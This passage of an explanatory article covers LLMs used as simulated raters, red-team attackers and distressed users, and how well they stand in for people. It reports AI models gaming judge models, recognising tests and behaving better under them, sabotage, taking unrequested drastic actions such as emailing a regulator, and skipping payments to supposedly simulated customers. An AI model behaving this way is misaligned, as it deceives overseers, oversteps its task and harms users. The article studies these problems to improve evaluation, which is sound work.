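| Ben | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.043 | No |

Ben's p-value would have to be below 0.027 after the correction. The model beats two of the three people and passes. If ε were zero, it would not have beaten any of them.

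The result therefore depends heavily on ε. In tests on ten datasets, Calderon and colleagues found that almost no model passed with ε below 0.05 and almost every model passed with ε above 0.3. With their recommended values, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations. Of the ten datasets, MT-Bench is the closest to AlpacaFarm's task.

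Calderon and colleagues also prove that a model gets a perfect score by always predicting the majority's choice. Passing the test thus shows that a model can replace a rater when the developer wants one good label per item. AlpacaFarm needed simulated annotators that disagree with people as often as people disagree with one another, which the test doesn't show.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) is a successor that works even when different people rate different items. It draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement within the panel changes. By default, the model passes if one can be confident that disagreement rises by no more than 10 percent. The study covered 201 combinations of 18 models and 20 datasets, and whether a model passed depended mainly on the task. Models passed in 35 percent of combinations with the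 standard prompt, and in 47 percent when each model used its best prompt.

### Whose judgments the model reproduces

Models can match raters as a whole while matching some groups better than others. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were, and compared their ratings with those of different demographic groups. The models matched White and college-educated raters best. Models trained to follow instructions matched White raters more closely than Black raters, by an average margin equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings one step on the five-point scale.

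Telling the model to rate as a member of a particular group tended to move its ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. But *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that such instructions help models approximate human ratings, generally about as well for minority groups as for dominant ones.

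The two studies may disagree because the 2025 study measured the average size of the errors, while Occhipinti and colleagues compared the full spread of ratings. In one of their examples, four men and four women gave a comment the same average rating for offensiveness. The men all chose middling ratings, whereas two women found it not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. A model can get that average right without reproducing the women's disagreement. But Occhipinti and colleagues had only about six ratings per text, so their estimate of any one group's spread is rough.

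Omar and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the panels came from all raters, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. If a developer uses one of those three to train an assistant, the answers the assistant learns to treat as safe will fit some users better than others, and the developer won't see this in the overall test.

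### Different models, different conclusions

Small rating errors can change the conclusion of a study. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from social science with 18 models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's. Even with the best of these models, about 31 percent of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. In most of these cases, the analysis missed a real effect.

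The researchers could also reach nearly any conclusion they wanted by choosing among the models and a few paraphrased prompts. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination produced a statistically significant effect. On average, the wording of the prompt had little influence on the risk of error, but someone who tries many combinations can report only the one whose error supports the conclusion they want.

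Developers who use a model to judge whether a new assistant is better than the old one are testing a hypothesis in the same way. Errors were most common when results were close to the threshold for significance, as they often are in comparisons between similar versions. Choosing the judge and prompt before seeing any results would prevent deliberate selection, but not accidental errors.

### Correcting many simulated ratings with a few human ones

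Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to combine the two kinds of rating in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The model rates a large sample, people rate a small one, and the model rates the small one too, which shows how far off it is on average. The estimate is

λ × (model's average on the large sample) + average over the small sample of (human rating − λ × model's rating).

When λ is 1, the estimate is the model's average plus a correction for its bias, and when λ is 0, the estimate doesn't use the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased.

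Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new assistant to the old one. A model judge prefers the new one in 62 percent of 10,000 comparisons. People rate another 400 and prefer it in 53 percent of them, while the judge prefers it in 61 percent of the same 400. The judge is therefore 8 points too generous, and the corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54 percent. If the judge and the people agree on 80 percent of the 400 comparisons, the results are:

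| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62% | ±1.0 points |
| People alone | 53% | ±4.9 points |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 54% | ±4.4 points |
| Combined, λ = 0.6 | 53.6% | ±3.9 points |

The judge alone gives the smallest margin of error, but its estimate is wrong by far more than that margin. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's ratings track people's. *PPI++* (2023) shows how to estimate λ from the data, and reports that the resulting estimate is essentially never worse than one from human ratings alone.

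The reduction in human ratings is often modest. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number needed falls by about R², the square of the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's. In the example, R² is 0.36, so the developer needs about 36 percent fewer. If the judge agreed with people 65 percent of the time, and both the judge and people chose each assistant half the time, the correlation would be 0.3 and the reduction 9 percent. People disagree so much about which answer is better that even an excellent judge can't predict an individual rater's choice very well.

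This method can remove a steady bias, such as the inflated ratings that simulated customers gave on τ-bench, but only if the sample of people is representative. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the estimate is biased if the missing human ratings differ systematically from the ones collected, and that the margins of error are too small if the developer reuses the data that trained the model. Baumann and colleagues tested related corrections and found that they controlled false positives but increased the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points.

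### Training against a model judge

The correction also applies only to the assistant whose answers people rated. According to the gap formula, training makes the assistant give more of the answers that the judge overrates. A judge that overrated the assistant by 8 points before training may overrate it by 30 points afterwards, so the developer needs new human ratings.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against small judge models and used a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to check the results. All the policies eventually earned very high rewards from the judges they trained with. When those judges answered immediately, the larger model's ratings of the policies dropped to a very low level. Judges that reasoned before answering produced policies that were better at their peak, but these also got worse with further training. The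 larger model's ratings may have systematic errors too, so the true decline could be smaller or larger.

Switching judges doesn't always reveal that a policy has learned to exploit its judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou (2026) that trained policies on grade-school math. The judge accepted a growing share of their solutions while accuracy stayed flat, and judges from other model families accepted the same errors. A developer can catch this in math by checking the answers, but a cross-simulator test of an assistant that gives advice could miss it.

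The exploits can be very simple. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the judge gave high scores for certain keywords, so a program that automatically improved prompts rewrote the prompt to make every explanation open with a standard passage full of them. Even without an exploit, this type of judge matched human labels only 51.9 percent of the time on the full set of 54 repositories, compared with 80 percent on the 15 code directories the researchers had used to tune it.

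### When models rate better than people

Paid raters get tired, misread guidelines and sometimes click at random, so imitating them isn't always the right goal. Omar and colleagues had correct labels for one set of small photographs, which people labeled correctly 94 percent of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate. Eight of them passed the replacement test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. On this task, using a good model instead of another paid rater is an improvement, and validating the model means checking its accuracy.

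Preferences have no correct answers. In 49 of the 71 cases where a model passed the replacement test with the standard prompt, it also raised agreement within the panel. The extra agreement helps a developer who wants to know which answer most people would choose, but it is an error if the developer wants to know how many people would choose the other answer or how training with real raters will turn out. For such cases, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test, which a model fails if it makes the panel too consistent.

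A pass means little if the human raters barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Most of the datasets in which people compared AI outputs fell below that level.

Comparing simulated annotators with human raters also can't reveal a mistake that both make. In AlpacaFarm, people picked the longer answer 62 percent of the time, and the simulated annotators did so 64 percent of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the average answer length from 278 to 570 characters. If the extra length didn't help users, both kinds of rater were wrong to favor it.

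## Simulated attackers and vulnerable users in safety testing

A *red-teamer* attacks a system to find its weaknesses before someone else exploits them. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to the 1960s, when the US military used Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. A red-teamer testing an AI assistant might try to make it insult someone or help with a crime. Anthropic collected and released 38,961 such attacks for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

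People write attacks slowly, which limits their number and variety. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, therefore had one language model write test questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier then flagged tens of thousands of offensive replies.

### What finding nothing is worth

A simulated attacker can be useful without being realistic. If a message that no person would type gets an assistant to give dangerous instructions, the assistant is able to give them, and the developer should fix that. But if the attacker finds nothing, the developer still doesn't know whether other attackers would succeed.

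Suppose a simulated attacker makes 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)^3000.

It falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.001. The developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that this attacker succeeds in fewer than about 0.1 percent of attempts. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.)

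The calculation fails if the attempts aren't independent. An attacker with 30 ideas might reword each one 100 times. If the rewording makes no difference, the developer has effectively seen only 30 independent attempts, and the limit rises to 9.5 percent.

The limit also doesn't apply to other attackers. If 5 percent of real attacks use an approach that the simulated attacker never tries, all of them could succeed without affecting the results of the 3,000 attempts, or of any further attempts by the same attacker.

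An attack success rate of even 0.1 percent isn't low if an attacker can keep trying, because 1,000 independent attempts at that rate produce at least one success 63 percent of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore includes a stricter score for attackers that adapt over several messages, in which the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts. Another test hid malicious instructions in material that an agent reads while working. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of these attacks, up from 96.23 percent. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would have dropped from 98 percent to 19 percent, which is still high.

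As with simulated users, a model trained against simulated attackers may learn to handle only those attackers. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and kept its adaptive attackers out of training. These are cross-simulator tests, so they can miss blind spots that the held-out attackers share with the ones used in training. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution to its alignment results that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

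Some failures that simulated attackers find aren't real. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), an automated attacker asked how to tell whether a cat is a good friend. The model politely replied that cats can't be friends with humans, and the classifier rated the reply 99 percent likely to be toxic.

The harm may also depend on how a person reacts. Anthropic tested whether a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals could run an influence campaign. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. A test with simulated people can show that a model will give dangerous instructions, but not that it would change a real voter's mind.

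### People and programs as attackers

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual attacks on the same challenges. Automated attacks succeeded more often on most challenges, particularly where systematic search or pattern matching helped. Manual attacks sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning.

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) also included a small comparison with human attackers. None of them got a reply that the classifier rated more likely toxic than not, which the paper presents as a strength of automation. The comparison probably overstates the automated attacker's advantage, because an attacker rewarded by a classifier can learn to trigger the classifier's mistakes as well as the model's, and the human participants had no such practice.

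Success rates don't show whether people and programs find the same failures. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) offers a hint, although it compares strategies that people had devised with strategies that a program had devised, and the same program carried out both. Human strategies alone succeeded 75 percent of the time, the program's own 78 percent, and both together 82 percent. (The text gives 86 percent for the last figure.) If the two sets had failed on unrelated requests, and the program could try both sets on every request, the combined rate would have been

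1 − 0.25 × 0.22 = 94.5 percent.

The actual figure is much closer to 78, so the two sets seem to have worked on mostly the same requests, though each still added something.

A red team could measure overlap directly by counting distinct failures. Suppose people find 40 failures and a program finds 60, including 20 that people also found, for a combined total of 80. Using the formula ecologists use to estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, the estimated total is 40 × 60 / 20 = 120, which leaves about 40 failures undiscovered. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent. If people and programs both tend to find the easy failures, the overlap will be too large and the formula will underestimate the total.

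The variety of attacks matters for the same reason. An attacker that succeeds 90 percent of the time by exploiting one weakness is less informative than one that succeeds 10 percent of the time by exploiting twenty. Reinforcement learning can produce the first kind of attacker because it rewards repeating what worked. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate.

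Training an attacker doesn't always make its attacks much less varied. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the best trained attacker succeeded on 37.8 percent of attempts at goals outside its training, compared with 20.9 percent for the baseline. Its successful attacks were slightly less varied than an untrained model's, but among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also produced more varied attacks. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both success and variety, and sometimes made training collapse.

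A developer can also plant failures for the red team to find, to learn how likely the team is to miss a real one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage their developer and gave them, along with two harmless models, to a person working with an automated auditor. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. With so few models, this is limited evidence of reliable detection, because a team that catches only 37 percent of saboteurs would still catch three out of three 5 percent of the time. The saboteurs also had no training in hiding what they did, so the result doesn't extend to models that conceal their sabotage.

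### Simulated users in distress

Realism matters more for simulated vulnerable users than for simulated attackers, because a person in a crisis isn't trying to make a chatbot fail, and evaluators can't judge the chatbot's replies without considering who receives them. Telling someone to trust their own judgment may be good advice for a nervous job applicant but dangerous for a person with delusions.

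Some risks appear only as a conversation goes on. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may mention suicidal thoughts only in passing, after many messages. A reply that is safe once can also become harmful if the chatbot keeps repeating it without addressing the danger. A test in which the simulated user announces a crisis in the first message would miss both problems.

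The mental health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH, an open test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. One language model plays the user, and another judges the conversation on five points, including whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly and guided the user to human help. Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked an early version with clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026).

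Clinicians wrote ten user profiles that varied in suicide risk and in how openly the person would talk about it. Three language models each played all ten users with each of three chatbots, producing 90 conversations of up to 20 turns. Six clinicians rated the conversations, with three rating each one. They rated the chatbot's behavior on five points as best practice, suboptimal, potentially very harmful or not relevant.

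Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

The ratings form 1,350 pairs, each from two clinicians who rated the same point in the same conversation. The clinicians disagreed in 229 pairs, or 17.0 percent. Random ratings in the same proportions would disagree in about 72 percent of pairs, so α is 1 − 0.170 / 0.72, or roughly 0.77.

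| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' safety ratings compared with one another | α = 0.77 |
| Model judge compared with the clinicians' majority | α = 0.81 |
| Simulated user's suicide risk matched the profile | 71.6% |
| Simulated user's openness matched the profile | 36.5% |
| Realism as someone with mental health concerns | 3.43 out of 5 |
| Realism of the way of communicating | 2.89 out of 5 |

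The first two rows are good results for the judge, except that it missed between 15 and 23 percent of the behavior that most clinicians considered potentially very harmful, depending on the model used as judge. But both rows concern the scoring of simulated conversations, and agreement could be just as high even if no real person had ever talked like the simulated users.

The other four rows cover the simulated users, and those results are much weaker. Openness had three levels, so if the levels were equally common, random assignment would have matched the instructed level a third of the time. The simulated users did barely better. They were too open about as often as they were too guarded, so the test wasn't consistently too easy or too hard. But a developer can't use the test to learn how a chatbot does with guarded users, who are the hardest to help, because the simulated users instructed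 to be guarded often weren't.

*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that clinicians generally found the simulated users highly realistic in a small set of earlier conversations. Clinicians were less impressed in the larger study, where they most often complained that the users repeated themselves.

The developers have since changed the simulation. Belli and colleagues describe early simulated users who wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, put their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The newer version has 100 profiles, allows up to 30 turns, and instructs the users to leave if they don't expect any more useful information. Many now leave in apparent frustration. These users seem more like real people, but the agreement and realism figures are for the older version.

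The clinicians and the researchers all worked for Spring Health, and the researchers also own shares in it. The clinicians may have agreed with one another more because they shared an employer. Their realism ratings are a form of face validity, and a therapist who knows how patients talk in an office may not know what they type to a chatbot.

Other evaluations of simulated vulnerable users rely on similar checks. In *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients. This is more demanding than reading a transcript because the interviewer can ask an unexpected question. The interviewers rated these patients above those from the comparison systems. *SimAI* then used the simulation to test chatbots and found safety failures in long conversations.

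For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), ten internal experts rated 86 conversations. They gave the simulated users 3.07 out of 4 for realism and judged that 71 percent of the conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot. Such pressure helps testers find failures but does not help them estimate how common those failures are.

The chatbot in a test can also differ from the one people use, because researchers usually test models through the developer API rather than the public app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the API and the app in 56 conversations of 20 turns each about delusional and conspiratorial thinking.

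Real conversations would provide a better check on these simulated tests. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, to verify risk estimates from test sets. VERA-MH has so far used only simulated conversations, and Bentley and colleagues say they don't know whether its results carry over to real users.

### When the tested model recognizes the simulation

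Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized safety tests and told the researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a simulated user, the test makes it look safer than it is.

Let a be the share of test conversations in which the model recognizes the simulation. The measured failure rate is

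a × f_recognized + (1 − a) × f_unrecognized,

where the two f's are the failure rates in each case. If a model never fails when it recognizes a test, only the other conversations are informative. Should it recognize 90 percent of the 3,000 attempts, the developer has learned from 300, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. The developer may not know which 300 they were.

Researchers can estimate how often a model recognizes a test by counting how often it mentions one in its reasoning or replies. This gives a lower bound, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use.

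A third measure is the *realism win rate*. A language model acting as judge sees two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and picks the one it considers more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test, so 50 percent would mean that it can't tell them apart. This comparison probably gives something closer to an upper bound on how often models recognize tests, because the judge knows that one transcript is a test and has a real one to compare it with.

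Researchers have mostly applied the measure to Petri, an automated auditor in which a language model plays the user and invents the output of any software the tested model tries to use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri real instructions, tool descriptions and code to work with. In scenarios that tempted a model to cheat on a programming task, the win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly, which suggests either that recognizing a test had little effect on cheating or that the tests were still too easy to recognize.

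The win rate depends on incidental details of the comparison, such as the order of the transcripts. Menon, in *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile*, found that judges favored whichever transcript came second. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, changing the order moved the win rate by 30 to 43 points. Showing each pair in both orders balances out this bias, but Sonnet still picked the test transcript over the real one in 28 to 45 percent of pairs. When it rated the same transcripts one at a time, it scored every test below every real conversation.

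Judges also mistake real conversations for simulated ones. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 considered real conversations less realistic if they involved harmful requests. A test involving such requests may therefore never reach 50 percent, however well the simulated user imitates a person. This is also slightly reassuring, because a model that mistakes real harmful requests for tests may behave as well on them as it does in tests.

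### Making audits more realistic

Better-written messages don't solve the problem. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes giving Petri a text generator that imitated real users' opening messages. The win rate rose from 23 to 47 percent for first messages but didn't improve for whole conversations. The judge's explanations still cited stories that unfolded too neatly and the harmful subject itself, though they no longer cited coherent, detailed writing by someone supposedly in crisis. Someone reading single messages would have missed most of this, just as they would miss harm that builds up over a conversation.

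Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues had the auditor draft several versions of each action (*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, 2026). A copy of the model being tested criticized the drafts and chose the one that seemed most like real use.

| Tested model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Concerning behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
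| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

A copy of the tested model also judged the finished transcripts, so some of the gain may come from matching what that judge scores highly, as when a user simulator learned to produce text that a fixed judge of naturalness rated well. But the models also mentioned less often that they were being tested, and different judges measured that.

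A developer who used only the standard audits would have worried about the wrong behavior in both models. In those audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing, but the realistic audits seldom put it in a situation that prompted this. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests when the simulated user stated them bluntly, but it often went along when the harm came up gradually in routine work.

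These changes don't isolate the effect of recognizing a test, because the method made the requests subtler as well as harder to recognize as tests. Sonnet might have gone along with a gradual request even if it had known about the test. It often complied after noting the problem in its reasoning.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also used the same amount of computing to run longer audits with several branches. The worst branch contained more concerning behavior than the realistic audits did, but was less realistic. This fits the asymmetry in red-teaming, where more attempts help a developer who is looking for failures more than realism does, but realism is more useful if the developer has found none and wants to know whether to trust that result.

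Suppressing a model's internal recognition that it is being tested tests more directly how that recognition affects its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs of recognition in about 29 percent of audit conversations. When researchers reduced the associated activity, the model cooperated more with misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Even then, it misbehaved less than two earlier models that had not been altered this way. Anthropic has likewise found only modest effects on behavior in Sonnet 5 so far.

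A model can also behave worse because it recognizes a simulation. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 ran a simulated business and reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". This failure may not happen with real customers, but developers should not dismiss it, because a model that mistook real customers for simulated ones could treat them the same way.

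### Starting from real conversations

The surest way to make the user messages in a safety test realistic is to take them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between users and an older ChatGPT model, cut them off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The new model showed signs of thinking it was being tested about as often as models do in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

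OpenAI checked these forecasts after release. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a type of cheating called calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the real product.

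Williams and colleagues also included a null model, which forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Across all 20 categories, their method wasn't reliably better than the null model. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the categories a developer most needs to know about.

This method replaces the simulated user for only one reply, so it can't show how a distressed person would react to that reply or what would happen twenty messages later. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a compromise: an automated auditor takes over a real session partway through and continues it. The paper checks realism by comparing the continuation's win rate with that of the real session it came from. That way, if a judge already finds the real session suspicious,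 this isn't counted against the simulated user.
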